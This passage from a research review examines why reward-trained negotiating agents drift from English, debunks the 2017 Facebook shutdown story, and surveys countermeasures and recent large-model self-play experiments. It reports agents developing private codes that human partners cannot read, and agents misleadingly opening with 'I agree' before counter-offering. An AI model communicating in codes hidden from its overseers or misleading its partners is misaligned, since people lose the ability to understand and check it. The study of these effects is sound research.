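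The dates support him. The June blog post already describes the frozen partner and the supervised updates, so the drifting runs must have ended before the work became public, more than six weeks before the headlines about pulling the plug. Facebook released the code along with the paper in June. The lab's publications page dates the finished paper by Lewis and colleagues to 8 September 2017, over a month after the supposed shutdown.

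Some corrections of the shutdown story were also inaccurate. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) correctly reported that nobody had shut down an AI, but it attributed the nonsense to "a software bug" that the researchers had found and fixed. Lewis and Batra describe no bug. The program rewarded the models for good deals, as its designers intended, but they had not included English in the reward. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, reports that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots to speak only English, which makes the remedy sound stricter than it was. The supervised updates and the frozen partner made human-like messages more likely but did not require them.

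The claim that the drifted messages were efficient has survived most of the corrections. Fast Company wrote of bots getting the best deal with "more speed and efficiency" than people could, and Kahn repeated in 2026 that the private language was "the most efficient way to negotiate with another bot". The only published conversation gives the claim little support. Alice's messages are about 20 words each, compared with 7.6 for the people whose dialogues the models had learned from, and after twelve messages the two models had still not reached a deal. Lewis and colleagues never published the drifted pair's scores, so readers cannot tell whether leaving English helped the models bargain.

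## Why joint training pulls messages away from English, and what holds them back

Two negotiators can drift away from English even if doing so doesn't improve their bargaining, as long as it doesn't make it worse. The reward depends only on the deal, so "I'd like all three hats, please" and "hats hats hats me" earn the same reward if they lead to the same deal.

Whether a message works depends on how the partner currently responds to it, and in joint training the partner keeps adapting to the messages it receives. If one model starts writing "hats hats hats me" and the other learns to respond, both still earn their points, and nothing in the training pushes them back to English. English has an initial advantage because both models learned it from people, but that advantage lasts only while each model's partner reliably uses it.

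### Swapping two words

Suppose a sender wants either the hats or the ball, with equal probability, and can write only "hats" or "ball". The partner reads the message and leaves either the hats or the ball for the sender. Both score 1 if the sender gets what it wanted and 0 otherwise.

| | Partner reads the words in English | Partner reads them swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses the words in English | 1 | 0 |
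| Sender uses them swapped | 0 | 1 |

If both models swap the words "hats" and "ball", they still score 1 in every game, as they did in English. But suppose a person replaces the receiving model. When the sender needs the hats, it writes "ball" and the person leaves the ball, and the reverse happens when it needs the ball. The pair scores 0 every time, which is worse than the 0.5 they would average if the person ignored the messages and guessed.

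Jacob and colleagues used their game of red and blue buttons to work out when such a swap happens. In terms of hats and balls, let *p* be the probability that the sender uses a word in its English sense, and *q* the probability that the partner takes it in that sense. The average score is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Training raises each side's probability while the other's is above one half and lowers it while the other's is below. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends in a complete swap if *p* + *q* starts below 1.

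Suppose the partner understands English fairly well (*q* = 0.6) but the sender often mixes up the words (*p* = 0.3). The partner's habits pull the sender towards English, but the sender's habits pull the partner away from it twice as hard, because 0.3 is twice as far from one half as 0.6 is. The partner drops below one half first, and from then on each side pushes the other towards the swapped meanings. The average score, which is the only measure the training uses, rises from 0.46 to 1.

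When both agents start at 0.95, they move the other way, to perfect English. The reward in this game reinforces a convention that both agents already follow reliably, so the claim that nothing pulls the pair back toward English is too strong for common words in a model that knows English well.

The protection fails where several wordings work equally well. If the partner treats "hats" and "hats hats" alike, both earn the same score, and the sender comes to prefer one by chance. REINFORCE adds a lot of this randomness because it strengthens every token in a winning conversation, including those that didn't affect the outcome. Once the sender stops writing plain "hats", the partner's reading of it no longer affects the score, so its meaning can change without penalty. A pair of negotiators could drift far from English this way without their score ever dropping.

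### When the players want different things

Unlike the pair in the toy game, bargainers have only partly shared goals. The usual reference point is a 1982 result by Crawford and Sobel. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) summarises it as showing that no communication is to be expected once the players' interests diverge by some finite amount. In a game of pure rivalry, the receiver does best to ignore the messages, so the sender loses nothing by sending the same one whatever it knows.

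Competition allows drift because it removes the need to be understood. Partners who share a goal must at least agree on some code, though it may not be English. Messages between rational rivals can be meaningless, in which case English has no advantage over any other text.

Cao and colleagues tested this with small networks that started without any language. Two players divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had private values for the items, much as in Deal or No Deal. They could send strings of symbols with no set meaning, as well as formal proposals, and the researchers could open or close each channel. Both players learned at the same time. Selfish players earned their own score, while "prosocial" players earned the sum of the two.

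Selfish players gained nothing from the symbols. They reached 75% of the highest possible joint score when they could exchange only symbols, 77% when they could exchange nothing, and 87% with both channels open. Most of their messages were one symbol repeated, whatever items were on the table. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the players' private values from the messages. It was right 21% and 25% of the time for the two selfish players, compared with 20% for a classifier that saw no messages.

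Prosocial players reached 99% with symbols alone, only slightly more than the 95% they reached without communicating. The symbols clearly meant something, though, because the classifier guessed the second player's values correctly 81% of the time. It guessed the first player's correctly only 26% of the time. The first player mostly listened, and in one published game it sent the symbol 3 six times on every turn. A player may therefore repeat itself because it has nothing to gain by talking or because its partner does the talking, so repetition alone doesn't show whether a pair has a working code.

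The codes also differed from one pair of players to another. In one community of prosocial players, several second players learned with the same first player, but the rankings of their most used symbol pairs were only weakly correlated, at between about −0.23 and 0.27.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that communication emerged under partial competition with standard learning methods. Its experiments use a modified sender-and-receiver game in which the degree of conflict can vary, and the amount of communication was proportional to the amount of cooperation. This agrees with the survey *Emergent Language* (2024), which rules out meaningful communication only in fully competitive or manipulative settings.

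Real bargaining lies between pure cooperation and pure rivalry. Haggling over a single price is closer to pure rivalry than dividing books and hats, so by this reasoning the players have less incentive to keep their messages meaningful. The theory also assumes rational players. A partner trained on human dialogues may treat messages as true when a rational rival would ignore them, and a learner can then gain by sending them.

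### Why English does not arise by itself

If English were the easiest code to learn, a pair of models that had drifted away from it might return to it. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested a similar idea in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One model saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. The other had to find out two of those attributes by asking questions over two rounds. Both models started with meaningless symbols and received the same reward, based on the final answer.

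The pair identified every training object correctly in every version of the game, but most of the codes they invented were unlike any human language. When each model had 64 symbols, the answering model ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of code numbers. A red, filled triangle was "14, 31" or "40, 1". With this code, the pair found both attributes of only 25.6% of the objects they had not trained on.

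Cutting the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers raised accuracy on new objects to 38.5%, but the same symbol still meant different things in different rounds. Each symbol took on one stable meaning only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answers to four symbols and also erased the answering model's memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects then rose to 74.4%.

So a language with reusable words is one of many codes that earn full reward, and reward alone doesn't favour it. The result is weaker evidence about models that start in English, because they only need to keep a good code, not discover one. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker from nothing on the picture game, and it developed a private code. On the harder pairs, its training partner picked the right scene 98% of the time, while people were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

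### Freezing one side

Each countermeasure blocks a different step in the process that causes drift. Freezing one partner stops the two models from adapting to each other. In the toy game, if *q* stays at 0.95, the reward always pulls the sender towards English, even if it has already swapped most of its words.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) compared freezing with several alternatives in a translation game. One recurrent network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Before reward training, the English had a BLEU score of 29.4 and the German 15.7.

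| Training | Change in German score | English |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks learn from the reward | +11.3 | Falls by 10.2 |
| The English writer stays frozen | +5.3 | Unchanged |
| Human text mixed in, weight 0.1 | +11.8 | Drifts |
| Human text mixed in, weight 1 | +11.7 | No drift |
| Human text mixed in, weight 5 | +9.0 | No drift |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | No drift |

Freezing the network that wrote the English protected the language completely but lost more than half of the possible gain. In the 2017 negotiators, the learner wrote messages to a frozen partner, which gives weaker protection. The partner can't learn a new code, but nothing stops the learner from writing badly if the partner still concedes.

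He and colleagues show this happening in Deal or No Deal agents that they trained with the 2017 code and a frozen partner but without the supervised updates, a combination missing from the original paper. The agents tended to pick an offer and keep repeating a line such as "i need the ball". When people rated how human each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, the imitation model scored 3.8 and the reward-trained model scored 1.7.

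He and colleagues saw the same in price haggling, again with the partner frozen, using 6,682 human dialogues they had collected about used goods on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. The three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything written by the agent trained on its own gain, and 100% for the agents trained to reach equal outcomes or to keep the conversation going. One of these two agents told a seller twice that the seller's own fitness tracker was "in good condition condition".

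Freezing the partner also causes problems when the agents negotiate with people. The frozen partner imitated human dialogues and often agreed after a few turns of insistence, so the agents learned to insist. People got annoyed and left without a deal.

### Giving the wording a price

Mixing supervised updates into self-play, as Lewis and colleagues did in 2017, penalizes the model for sentences that no person would write.

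In the translation game, when the human text had little weight, the German improved but the English still drifted. A weight of 5 held the English in place, but the German improved about a quarter less. For the 2017 negotiators, the loss in bargaining points is unknown. The method also depends on the human text being close to the task. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, identifies collapses late in training as the method's main weakness.

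Supervised updates don't stop the partner's interpretation of messages from drifting, which is why the picture-game speaker trained on both captions and reward made more sense to its training partner than to people.

A KL penalty can limit drift without human text. It reduces the reward more as the model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model, grows. When an old and a new wording earn the same reward, even a small penalty favours the old one. The penalty works less well against a new wording that earns more, such as a successful bluff, because the model still benefits if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

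The penalty also measures how far the model's messages move from their original distribution, regardless of the direction. Suppose a model that wants the hats writes "hats" 95% of the time and "ball" 5% of the time, and training reverses those shares. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65 nats. Now suppose the model instead starts with "I'd like the hats" 95% of the time and "Could I have the hats?" 5% of the time, and training reverses those shares. The divergence is again 2.65 nats, so the penalty is the same, even though the first change misleads human partners and the second is harmless.

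In the picture game, a KL penalty stopped the collapse into repeated words but left the speaker harder for people to understand than the plain captioner. When Lazaridou and colleagues combined the penalty with a frozen listener trained on human captions, people's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, still just short of the captioner's. In bargaining, how much the penalty hurts performance would depend on how different the better strategy sounds, since the penalty discourages useful changes too.

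### Keeping the reward away from the words

He et al. wanted to train an agent's strategy without changing its language, so they split the agent into three parts. A parser with hand-written rules turns each incoming message into a dialogue act, a short label such as propose(price=50). A small network, the manager, reads the acts so far and picks the next one. A generator then finds a suitable human sentence in the collected dialogues, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the number. Reward training can't make the sentences ungrammatical because it changes only the manager, which chooses from fewer than ten types of act.

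The table gives results against people in Deal or No Deal. "Words" agents choose every word themselves, and "acts" agents use the three-part design.

| Agent | How human it seemed (1–5) | Games with a deal | Agent's score against the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 78% | 5.5 to 5.3 |
| Words, imitation only | 3.8 | 70% | 4.7 to 5.0 |
| Words, trained on own score | 1.7 | 33% | 2.9 to 1.8 |
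| Acts, imitation only | 3.2 | 67% | 5.2 to 5.0 |
| Acts, trained on own score | 2.8 | 38% | 3.3 to 2.3 |
| Acts, imitation plus hand-written rules | 4.2 | 72% | 5.2 to 5.2 |

The design kept the agent mostly human-like through reward training, with a drop of 0.4 points compared with 2.1 for the words agent. But both reward-trained agents' scores against people fell by almost two points, which suggests that stubbornness did more damage than bad English. In one haggle over a $60 fitness tracker, an acts agent trained to prolong conversations asked for $36 four times, politely and in different words, until the talks failed. The best automated agent had no reward training and followed simple rules, such as giving up the item it valued least compared with its partner.

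Dialogue acts do not stop the meaning of the offers themselves from drifting. If both sides learn, they can turn offers into a code, so that an opening demand for two hats might mean something other than a wish for two hats. Cao and colleagues saw signs of this when their prosocial players had a full ten turns and could communicate only through proposals. The players did better than pairs that could not communicate, and the researchers concluded that the players were slowly learning to pass information through the proposals.

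Reranking uses the same idea with a language model in place of stored sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues froze a caption-writing model, had it write 20 candidates for each picture, and trained a separate scorer on the reward to choose one. The scorer can choose only from those 20, so it can make a sentence at most 20 times as likely as it was under the frozen model. A string like "camping camping camping", which the captioner would almost never write, stays rare however well the listener responds to it.

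In the picture game, people understood Lazaridou and colleagues' best reranker more often than any other speaker, and training it against a frozen listener changed people's accuracy by only one point. The reranker earned less reward, however. Its training partner was right 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the partner of a speaker that could change its own words and had only light caption training. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's sentences with captions written by people, human accuracy reached 93%.

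Reranking can only choose among sentences that the frozen model generates. If a useful message has a 1% chance of appearing in each draft, a set of 20 drafts will contain it about 18% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to about 2%. Lazaridou and colleagues expected reranking to work poorly with general-purpose language models because the models' drafts may not fit the situation. Reranking also doesn't stop a listener that is still learning from attaching private meanings to correct sentences.

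### Correcting drift during training

Seeded iterated learning lets drift happen for a short time and then filters it out. Lu and colleagues copy a student model to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the reward for a limited number of steps, together with a copy of the student's receiving model. It then writes a set of example messages, and the student trains for a limited time to imitate them. The student's receiving model adjusts to the new messages, the researchers discard the teacher, and the cycle starts again from the improved student.

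The filter works because a student with limited practice picks up regular habits more easily than odd ones. In most cycles, the student's English was more predictable to an outside language model than its teacher's. But in a simpler game with invented words, the drift came back when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities for a long time, because the student then learned the odd habits too.

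In the translation game, the method gave the largest gain in German and kept the English score at its starting level. But it does not remove the cause of drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary joint training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German kept improving. Their follow-up study, which combines the method with supervised mixing, found that the original method predicts human text less well than supervised mixing does. They tested neither the original nor the combined method on bargaining, where a student would have to imitate its teacher's tactics as well as its wording.

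Jacob and colleagues instead have one listener serve several speakers with different goals. In the button game, they add a second speaker for whom the correct buttons are reversed. If the listener leans towards English at the start, the reward teaches each speaker to ask in English for the button it needs. This gives the listener a reason to keep reading the messages as English. Jacob and colleagues prove that the swap can no longer happen if the speakers start out identical.

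In their strategy game, they trained one executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules. Summed over the unit types, the probability of building a unit other than the one named was 1.98 for this executor and 2.98 for one trained with a single instructor. The shared executor also won more games under the original rules, 76.5% against 65.7%. Training with several instructors reduced misreadings but did not eliminate them, and the method needs speakers whose goals differ.

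### What recent training has kept

These experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks, most of them recurrent. Some of their methods are still used to train large language models. Freezing the partner is the most common one among the negotiators described earlier. Tabacof and Joglekar also vary the partner a little by using two frozen opponents.

GRPO in its original form includes a KL penalty, but developers can set its weight to zero, so knowing that a run used GRPO isn't enough to tell whether it had this protection.

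Filtered behaviour cloning, which Liao and colleagues use, is related to both reranking and seeded iterated learning, because the model learns only from whole games that it has already played. If it keeps half the games in a round and reproduces them faithfully, a phrase's share of games can at most double in that round. Over ten rounds, the share can still grow up to a thousandfold, and the method never trains on human text again.

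Length limits, like the 300-token cap that Liu and colleagues set, also have a precedent. When Lu and colleagues capped the English messages at the length of the French captions, the English score still fell, but by 6.0 points instead of 10.2.

Recent systems separate the formal offer from the message, much as He and colleagues separated strategy from wording. But when a language model writes both the offer and the message, reward training changes both, whereas in the older design it did not change the part that produced the sentences.

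## Shorter messages and a smaller vocabulary

The 2024 experiment by Liao and colleagues is the closest modern counterpart to the 2017 runs in which the negotiators drifted away from English. The same model played both sides, both sides changed together, and the main runs used no human negotiation data. GPT-3.5 kept writing English through ten rounds of self-play training. Its conversations became shorter and used fewer distinct words when each copy earned only its own score, but they became longer, and the vocabulary held steady or grew, when the two copies shared a combined score.

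### GPT-3.5 against itself

Liao and colleagues gave the starting model the rules of Deal or No Deal in a prompt but no sample conversations, because in early tests GPT-3.5 had copied the tactics in the samples. If the players in the samples revealed what each item was worth to them, the model did the same whether or not it helped. Without samples, training started from the model's ordinary chat style instead of the terse bargaining of crowd workers.

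The prompt for the own-score game also affected how the players talked. It instructed them to push back on suggestions that left them with too few points, and to submit a proposal only after exchanging a few messages. Ten alternative prompts gave average starting scores between 0.18 and 0.52 points, so the weak starting scores were not specific to this wording.

The table gives self-play results before training and after ten rounds of playing 500 games and fine-tuning on the better ones.

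| Result | Own score only, before | Own score only, after | Combined score, before | Combined score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Highest possible average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Games with a valid deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Pareto-optimal outcomes | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |

Dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives the average points per deal. For own-score players this barely changed, from about 5.9 to 6.0, so nearly all of their gain came from reaching deals more often. Combined-score players went from about 10 points per deal to 13, so they also found better divisions.

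The third objective, each player's own score minus the partner's, needed a different filter. The two scores in a game always sum to zero, and very few games gave either player a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in a valid deal worth zero. They report dialogue length and vocabulary only for the other two objectives.

### What happened to the conversations

Liao and colleagues noticed that the own-score dialogues were becoming more alike, so they measured dialogue length and vocabulary in 500 games from each round. The average own-score dialogue got steadily shorter, and the number of distinct words tended to fall. Combined-score dialogues grew much longer.

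N-gram entropy for sequences of two to five words fell under the own-score objective, where the plotted values lie between roughly 8 and 12, and stayed about level under the combined-score objective, at roughly 9 to 13.

The length figure is an average per game, and Liao and colleagues do not distinguish between fewer messages and shorter ones when they discuss the result. Only shorter messages would count as terseness. The trained models still sent some long messages, and some people who played against them lost deals because they hadn't read those messages to the end.

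Both measures tend to fall when there is less text, so part of the drop in each must come from the shorter games. Halving the amount of text lowers a sample's maximum possible entropy by one bit.

The same effect makes the combined-score result less reassuring. In the earlier example, a model with 1,000 rare words used about 632 of them in 500 games of 100 words each. If the games grew to 200 words, it should use about 865. If a model's vocabulary stayed the same size while its conversations grew, the model would be using a narrower range of words for a given amount of text.

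Changes in sampling can't explain any of these trends, because Liao and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 1 throughout, drawing words from the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. By contrast, the 2017 negotiators' sampling setting favoured stock replies.

### Whether long arguments were filtered out

Liao and colleagues suggest that the filter shortened the own-score dialogues. They found that models that argued for too long were more likely to "go off the rails" and fail to agree. Failed games score zero, so the filter drops them, and the next model learns from the shorter games that are left.

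Copying only the successful games would shorten the average game much more at the start of training than at the end. Suppose a failed game is twice as long as a successful one. Before training, 93.2% of games failed, so the average game would be about 1.93 times as long as a successful one, and copying only the successes would cut the average length by almost half. By the end, only 3.6% of games failed, so it would cut the average by less than 4%.

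The account therefore predicts that dialogue length will fall steeply while the agreement rate is climbing and change very little afterwards. If dialogues went on shrinking once nearly every game ended in a deal, something else must have shortened them. One possible cause is a more direct opening, like the one Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers learned, because a player that claims its books and hats at once needs fewer exchanges.

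A direct test would compare the lengths of failed and successful games within the same round. Liao and colleagues describe the pattern but do not report those lengths. They released their code, so another group could run the comparison.

The combined-score games provide a partial check. The filter removed failed games there too, yet the conversations grew longer, so length alone can't be what made games fail. The explanation has to be about arguing, which players who share a score have no reason to do. They gain by telling each other everything, and Liao and colleagues often saw them reveal exactly what each item was worth to them, which takes more words and leads to better divisions.

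Some of the growth may come from a drop in formatting errors. The game software ended a game after five formatting errors in a row, which before training happened in 22% of the combined-score games and 1% of the own-score games. If the abandoned combined-score games contained almost no conversation, eliminating them would raise the average length by about 28% without any change in how the players talked.

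A small training set could also have shrunk the own-score model's vocabulary. In the first round, at most 68 records could pass the filter, two from each of about 34 conversations (6.8% of 500 games). Words that didn't appear in those conversations got no reinforcement. But the combined-score model started from an equally small set and did not lose vocabulary, so the size of the set can't be the main cause unless the combined-score model's longer conversations hid the loss.

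Shorter conversations may have made the outcomes less efficient. Under the own-score objective, fewer than half of the outcomes were Pareto-optimal, compared with 76.9% of deals between the crowd workers in 2017. Players who say little about what they want are more likely to miss a useful swap of books for hats. But these players also had a reason to hide their preferences, so longer conversations might not have helped.

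### Why GPT-3.5 kept to English

Liao and colleagues point out that their result goes against the view that models need human examples of the task to keep their language readable. They offer three possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt to its own quirks. Ten rounds is up to 5,000 games, and Lewis described the 2017 models' language as changing after thousands of conversations, so the two experiments are similar in the number of games. They might differ in how many times the players adapted to each other. In Liao and colleagues' method, both copies stay fixed for 500 games, and then all the fine-tuning in that round uses the same set of finished conversations. A swap of "hats" and "ball" requires each side to respond repeatedly to the other's latest habits, and here the players had at most ten chances to do so.

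Another possibility is that stronger language models resist drift. GPT-3.5 had learned English from far more text than the 290,000 words the 2017 networks had, so its partner would have understood ordinary English reliably from the first game. In the two-word game described earlier, the reward strengthens a convention that both players already follow reliably. Liao and colleagues could not check how much the starting model mattered, because the two open models they tried, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve.

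They also suggest that self-play with one large model may be a little like population play, in which a learner practises against a varied group of partners so that it doesn't pick up conventions that only one of them understands. A language model is trained on text by a great many people and can imitate different kinds of speaker. This variety should help less as training goes on, because the own-score dialogues became more alike, and so did the partners the model played against.

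The purely competitive game is a problem for all three explanations because it produced the inverted proposals described earlier, in which each copy entered the other's share. This private convention formed in only ten rounds, despite strong pretraining and many imagined speakers. Liao and colleagues attribute it to the small number of games that ended in a valid deal, since a few odd successes could then dominate the training set.

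The training method probably helped too. Filtered behaviour cloning ignores bad games, whereas REINFORCE makes every token in them less likely. When REINFORCE lowers the probability of "hats" after "I'd like the", the lost probability goes to other words, and nothing ensures those words are sensible. Over many bad games, this can push a model towards text it would never have produced at the start.

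Within each round, imitation also stops increasing the use of a phrase once the model uses it as often as the kept games do. But small increases can add up over many rounds. If an opening phrase appears in 10% of all games and 12% of the kept ones, and its odds of appearing grow by the same factor each round, it will appear in about 46% of games after ten rounds. The model's messages would become less varied, but the phrase would still be good English.

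In a smaller comparison, Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human games collected in 2017. Its self-play score then peaked at 6.2, compared with 5.8 without those games. They didn't report vocabulary for these runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether human examples would have kept the messages more varied.

### Policy gradients on both sides

GPT-3.5 differed from the 2017 networks in its pretraining and its training method. To tell which difference kept its English from drifting, researchers would need to train a large pretrained model in self-play, updating both sides with a policy gradient method such as REINFORCE or GRPO. Several groups have trained models this way, though mostly to improve reasoning or cooperation.

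*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used REINFORCE to train a model on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. The Liu and colleagues who trained the price-haggling buyer are a different team. One set of parameters played both seats. The winner received 1 and the loser −1, and both players received 0 for a draw. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples, about ten times the number of games that GPT-3.5 played.

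With plain REINFORCE, the models' private reasoning fell from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within the first 100 to 200 steps, and some answers contained only a move, such as "bet". Liu and colleagues attribute this collapse to noisy updates. The two players' rewards always add up to zero, so a single running average over both is always zero. If the first player wins 70% of games and none are drawn, its average reward is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. Training then tends to strengthen whatever the first player writes and weaken whatever the second player writes, regardless of content.

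Their remedy keeps a separate average for each seat in each game, so a win from the first seat counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss from the second seat counts as −0.6. With this change, responses stayed around 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The SPIRAL team also chose not to divide each update by the length of the response, because dividing would give tokens in short responses more weight than tokens in long ones.

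This is the largest shortening reported in language-model self-play, but it happened in the hidden reasoning, which the other player never sees. It is still relevant to messages because the reward did not depend on the length of the reasoning, just as a bargaining reward does not depend on the length of a message. The main results in *SPIRAL* cover win rates, reasoning and scores on outside tests, and do not isolate the negotiators' messages to each other.

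The outside tests give some indirect evidence about the models' English. After training on all three games, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 44.5% on eight written tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, up from 34.0%, which would be surprising if its language had broken down. A copy trained only on Simple Negotiation won 39.1% of its trading games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 15.6% before training. Gemini must have been able to read its offers, though the messages around them could have been poor.

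*Breaking the Impasse* uses the same 400 steps and 128 samples for its bargaining games. In one game, the players split a fixed fund while each follows a hidden constraint attached to its role. The experiments compare training algorithms, including SPIRAL's, but not the style of the messages each produces.

The most informative game is Trust-and-Split. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed it for *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* so that talking would matter. In each round, two players privately receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither can tell from its own hand whether it has won, because rock, for example, beats scissors but loses to paper. Each player sends one message of any kind, and then both claim a number of coins at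 the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

If the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, the two players earn 100 and 0, an average of 50. If both claim all ten, they get five each and earn 50 and 5, an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against themselves with a version of GRPO in which each side earned only its own points. The agents told each other their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins, and separate runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended at the greedy average of 27.5. Once both players always claim ten coins, their messages can't affect what they earn, so the reward neither keeps the messages in English nor pushes them away from it. The agents kept sending honest messages after these had stopped being useful, which suggests that a pretrained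 model's language is fairly stable when nothing pushes against it.

When the agents earned the sum of both players' points, their average rose to 49.9, almost the maximum. They must have been telling each other their hands, but a high score alone can't show that "rock" still meant rock, because two copies that had swapped the meanings of "rock" and "paper" could score just as high.

Games between separately trained models help show whether agents have developed private codes. Piche and colleagues trained other agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that strengthens actions that help the partner when the game has been going well for the learner, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been going badly. These agents averaged 41.6 points with their own copies. When they played with the agents trained on the summed score, the two sides averaged 41.0. Separate private codes would probably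 have caused a larger drop. The evidence isn't conclusive, since both agents started from the same Qwen model and the game reveals the hands after every round, so a player could learn its partner's habits during play.

Advantage Alignment also drew some of the learner's opponents from saved older copies of the learner. An older copy still interprets messages as it did when it was saved, so training against it partly has the effect of freezing the partner. In Trust-and-Split, the older copies made little difference to the score, which was 42.1 without them and 41.3 with them.

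In Trust-and-Split, each player sends exactly one message per round, so total length can fall only if messages get shorter. This would make the game a cleaner test of terseness than Deal or No Deal, but the main results give payoffs and descriptions of typical exchanges, not word counts.

When Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Olmo3 7B Instruct, another open model, the entropy of its outputs rose sharply after about 400 steps in all three runs, and the outputs became malformed. Rising entropy is the opposite of narrowing, because the model's next word becomes harder to predict. The team had kept the prompt and settings chosen for Qwen, so poor settings may be to blame rather than joint training itself. Settings also mattered for Liao and colleagues. In their early runs at the default learning rate of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 failed to improve and its quality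 fell badly. They got their published results only after raising the rate to four times the default.

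## Repeated phrases and broken format

When GPT-3.5 was trained by self-play to maximise its own score, its conversations became more alike, but Liao and colleagues did not count the phrases it repeated. The most detailed counts come from Tabacof and Joglekar, who trained sellers to bargain over contracts. The sellers practised against frozen GPT buyers, so the experiment is not self-play, but it shows how reward training changes messages when the partner cannot adapt.

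### Within one dialogue and across many

A negotiator can repeat itself within a dialogue, for example by asking for the ball on every turn. It can also repeat itself across dialogues, by starting every negotiation with the same sentence whatever the items are. A partner with no memory of earlier dialogues can detect only the repetition within the current one.

Within a dialogue, a negotiator may repeat its demand, its wording or both. He and colleagues' parser labels a message "insist" when it makes the same offer as the previous one. Their agent that asked for $36 four times in different words was insisting, but a test for repeated wording would have missed this.

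Repetition across dialogues can hide in the totals. Suppose one seller picks at random among four openings in every negotiation, while another also has four openings but keeps each for a different kind of contract. If both use their four openings equally often, n-gram entropy is 2 bits for each seller, although only the second seller's openings have anything to do with the contract. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two cases with the identity

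H(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *X*) + I(*X*; *Z*),

where *X* is the input a model responds to and *Z* is the text it writes. H(*Z* | *X*) is the variety of the text for a single input, and I(*X*; *Z*), the mutual information, measures how much the text depends on the input. The random seller has 2 bits of variety and no mutual information. The other has no variety within a contract type and 2 bits of mutual information.

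Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for text that varies between samples for the same input but doesn't depend on the input. To detect it, they check which of, say, 64 inputs makes a text the model wrote most likely under the model. If the model ignores its inputs, this check finds the right one about 1.6% of the time, the same as guessing. Across their training runs, mutual information between input and text had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. They measured reasoning text in tasks such as planning and web navigation, but the same check would work on bargaining messages.

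### Copied messages and restated demands in 2017

The 2017 imitation model repeated stock messages before any training on reward. Lewis and colleagues found that 76% of the messages it wrote in self-play appeared in its training data. The new messages were overwhelmingly fluent English.

People also repeat each other a lot in this game. The human test dialogues contain about 3,500 messages, but only 2,083 different ones, so roughly 40% repeat an earlier message. The training set is about ten times larger, so an even greater share of human messages would probably match something in it. Lewis and colleagues don't give that share, so we can't tell from the 76% how much more repetitive the model was than people.

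Reward training and look-ahead made agents repeat themselves more within dialogues. Lewis and colleagues report that these agents tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. The agent that combined both methods averaged 7.2 turns per game with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. Restating a demand worked better on the frozen imitation model than on people.

The combined agent also tended to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, "I agree" usually comes near the end, and the other side rarely bargains further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern and predicted that the phrase would help get its offer accepted.

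*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) describes a weakness in look-ahead that could also make an agent restate its demands. If all ten candidate messages are paraphrases of one demand, choosing the best of them changes little. Yarats and Lewis's model first picks one of 50 learned message types and then writes the words, so look-ahead can compare different moves, and reward training adjusts only the choice of type. Even without reward training, this model scored 6.75 points against the word-by-word model, which scored 5.33 against a copy of itself. Yarats and Lewis report that reward training then improved the model's decisions without moving it away from human language.

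### Gemma sellers against frozen buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar trained Gemma 4 sellers with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters (2.3B to 31B). The seller always opens, and each side has up to twelve turns. On each turn the seller writes two or three sentences and then a formal offer in JSON, a format that software can read. Software adds the offered terms to a running list. The buyer reads the sentences and the list but not the JSON.

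The reward is the value of the final contract to the seller, scaled from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best. A failed negotiation scores −0.3. The seller loses 0.05 times the share of its turns that the software can't read.

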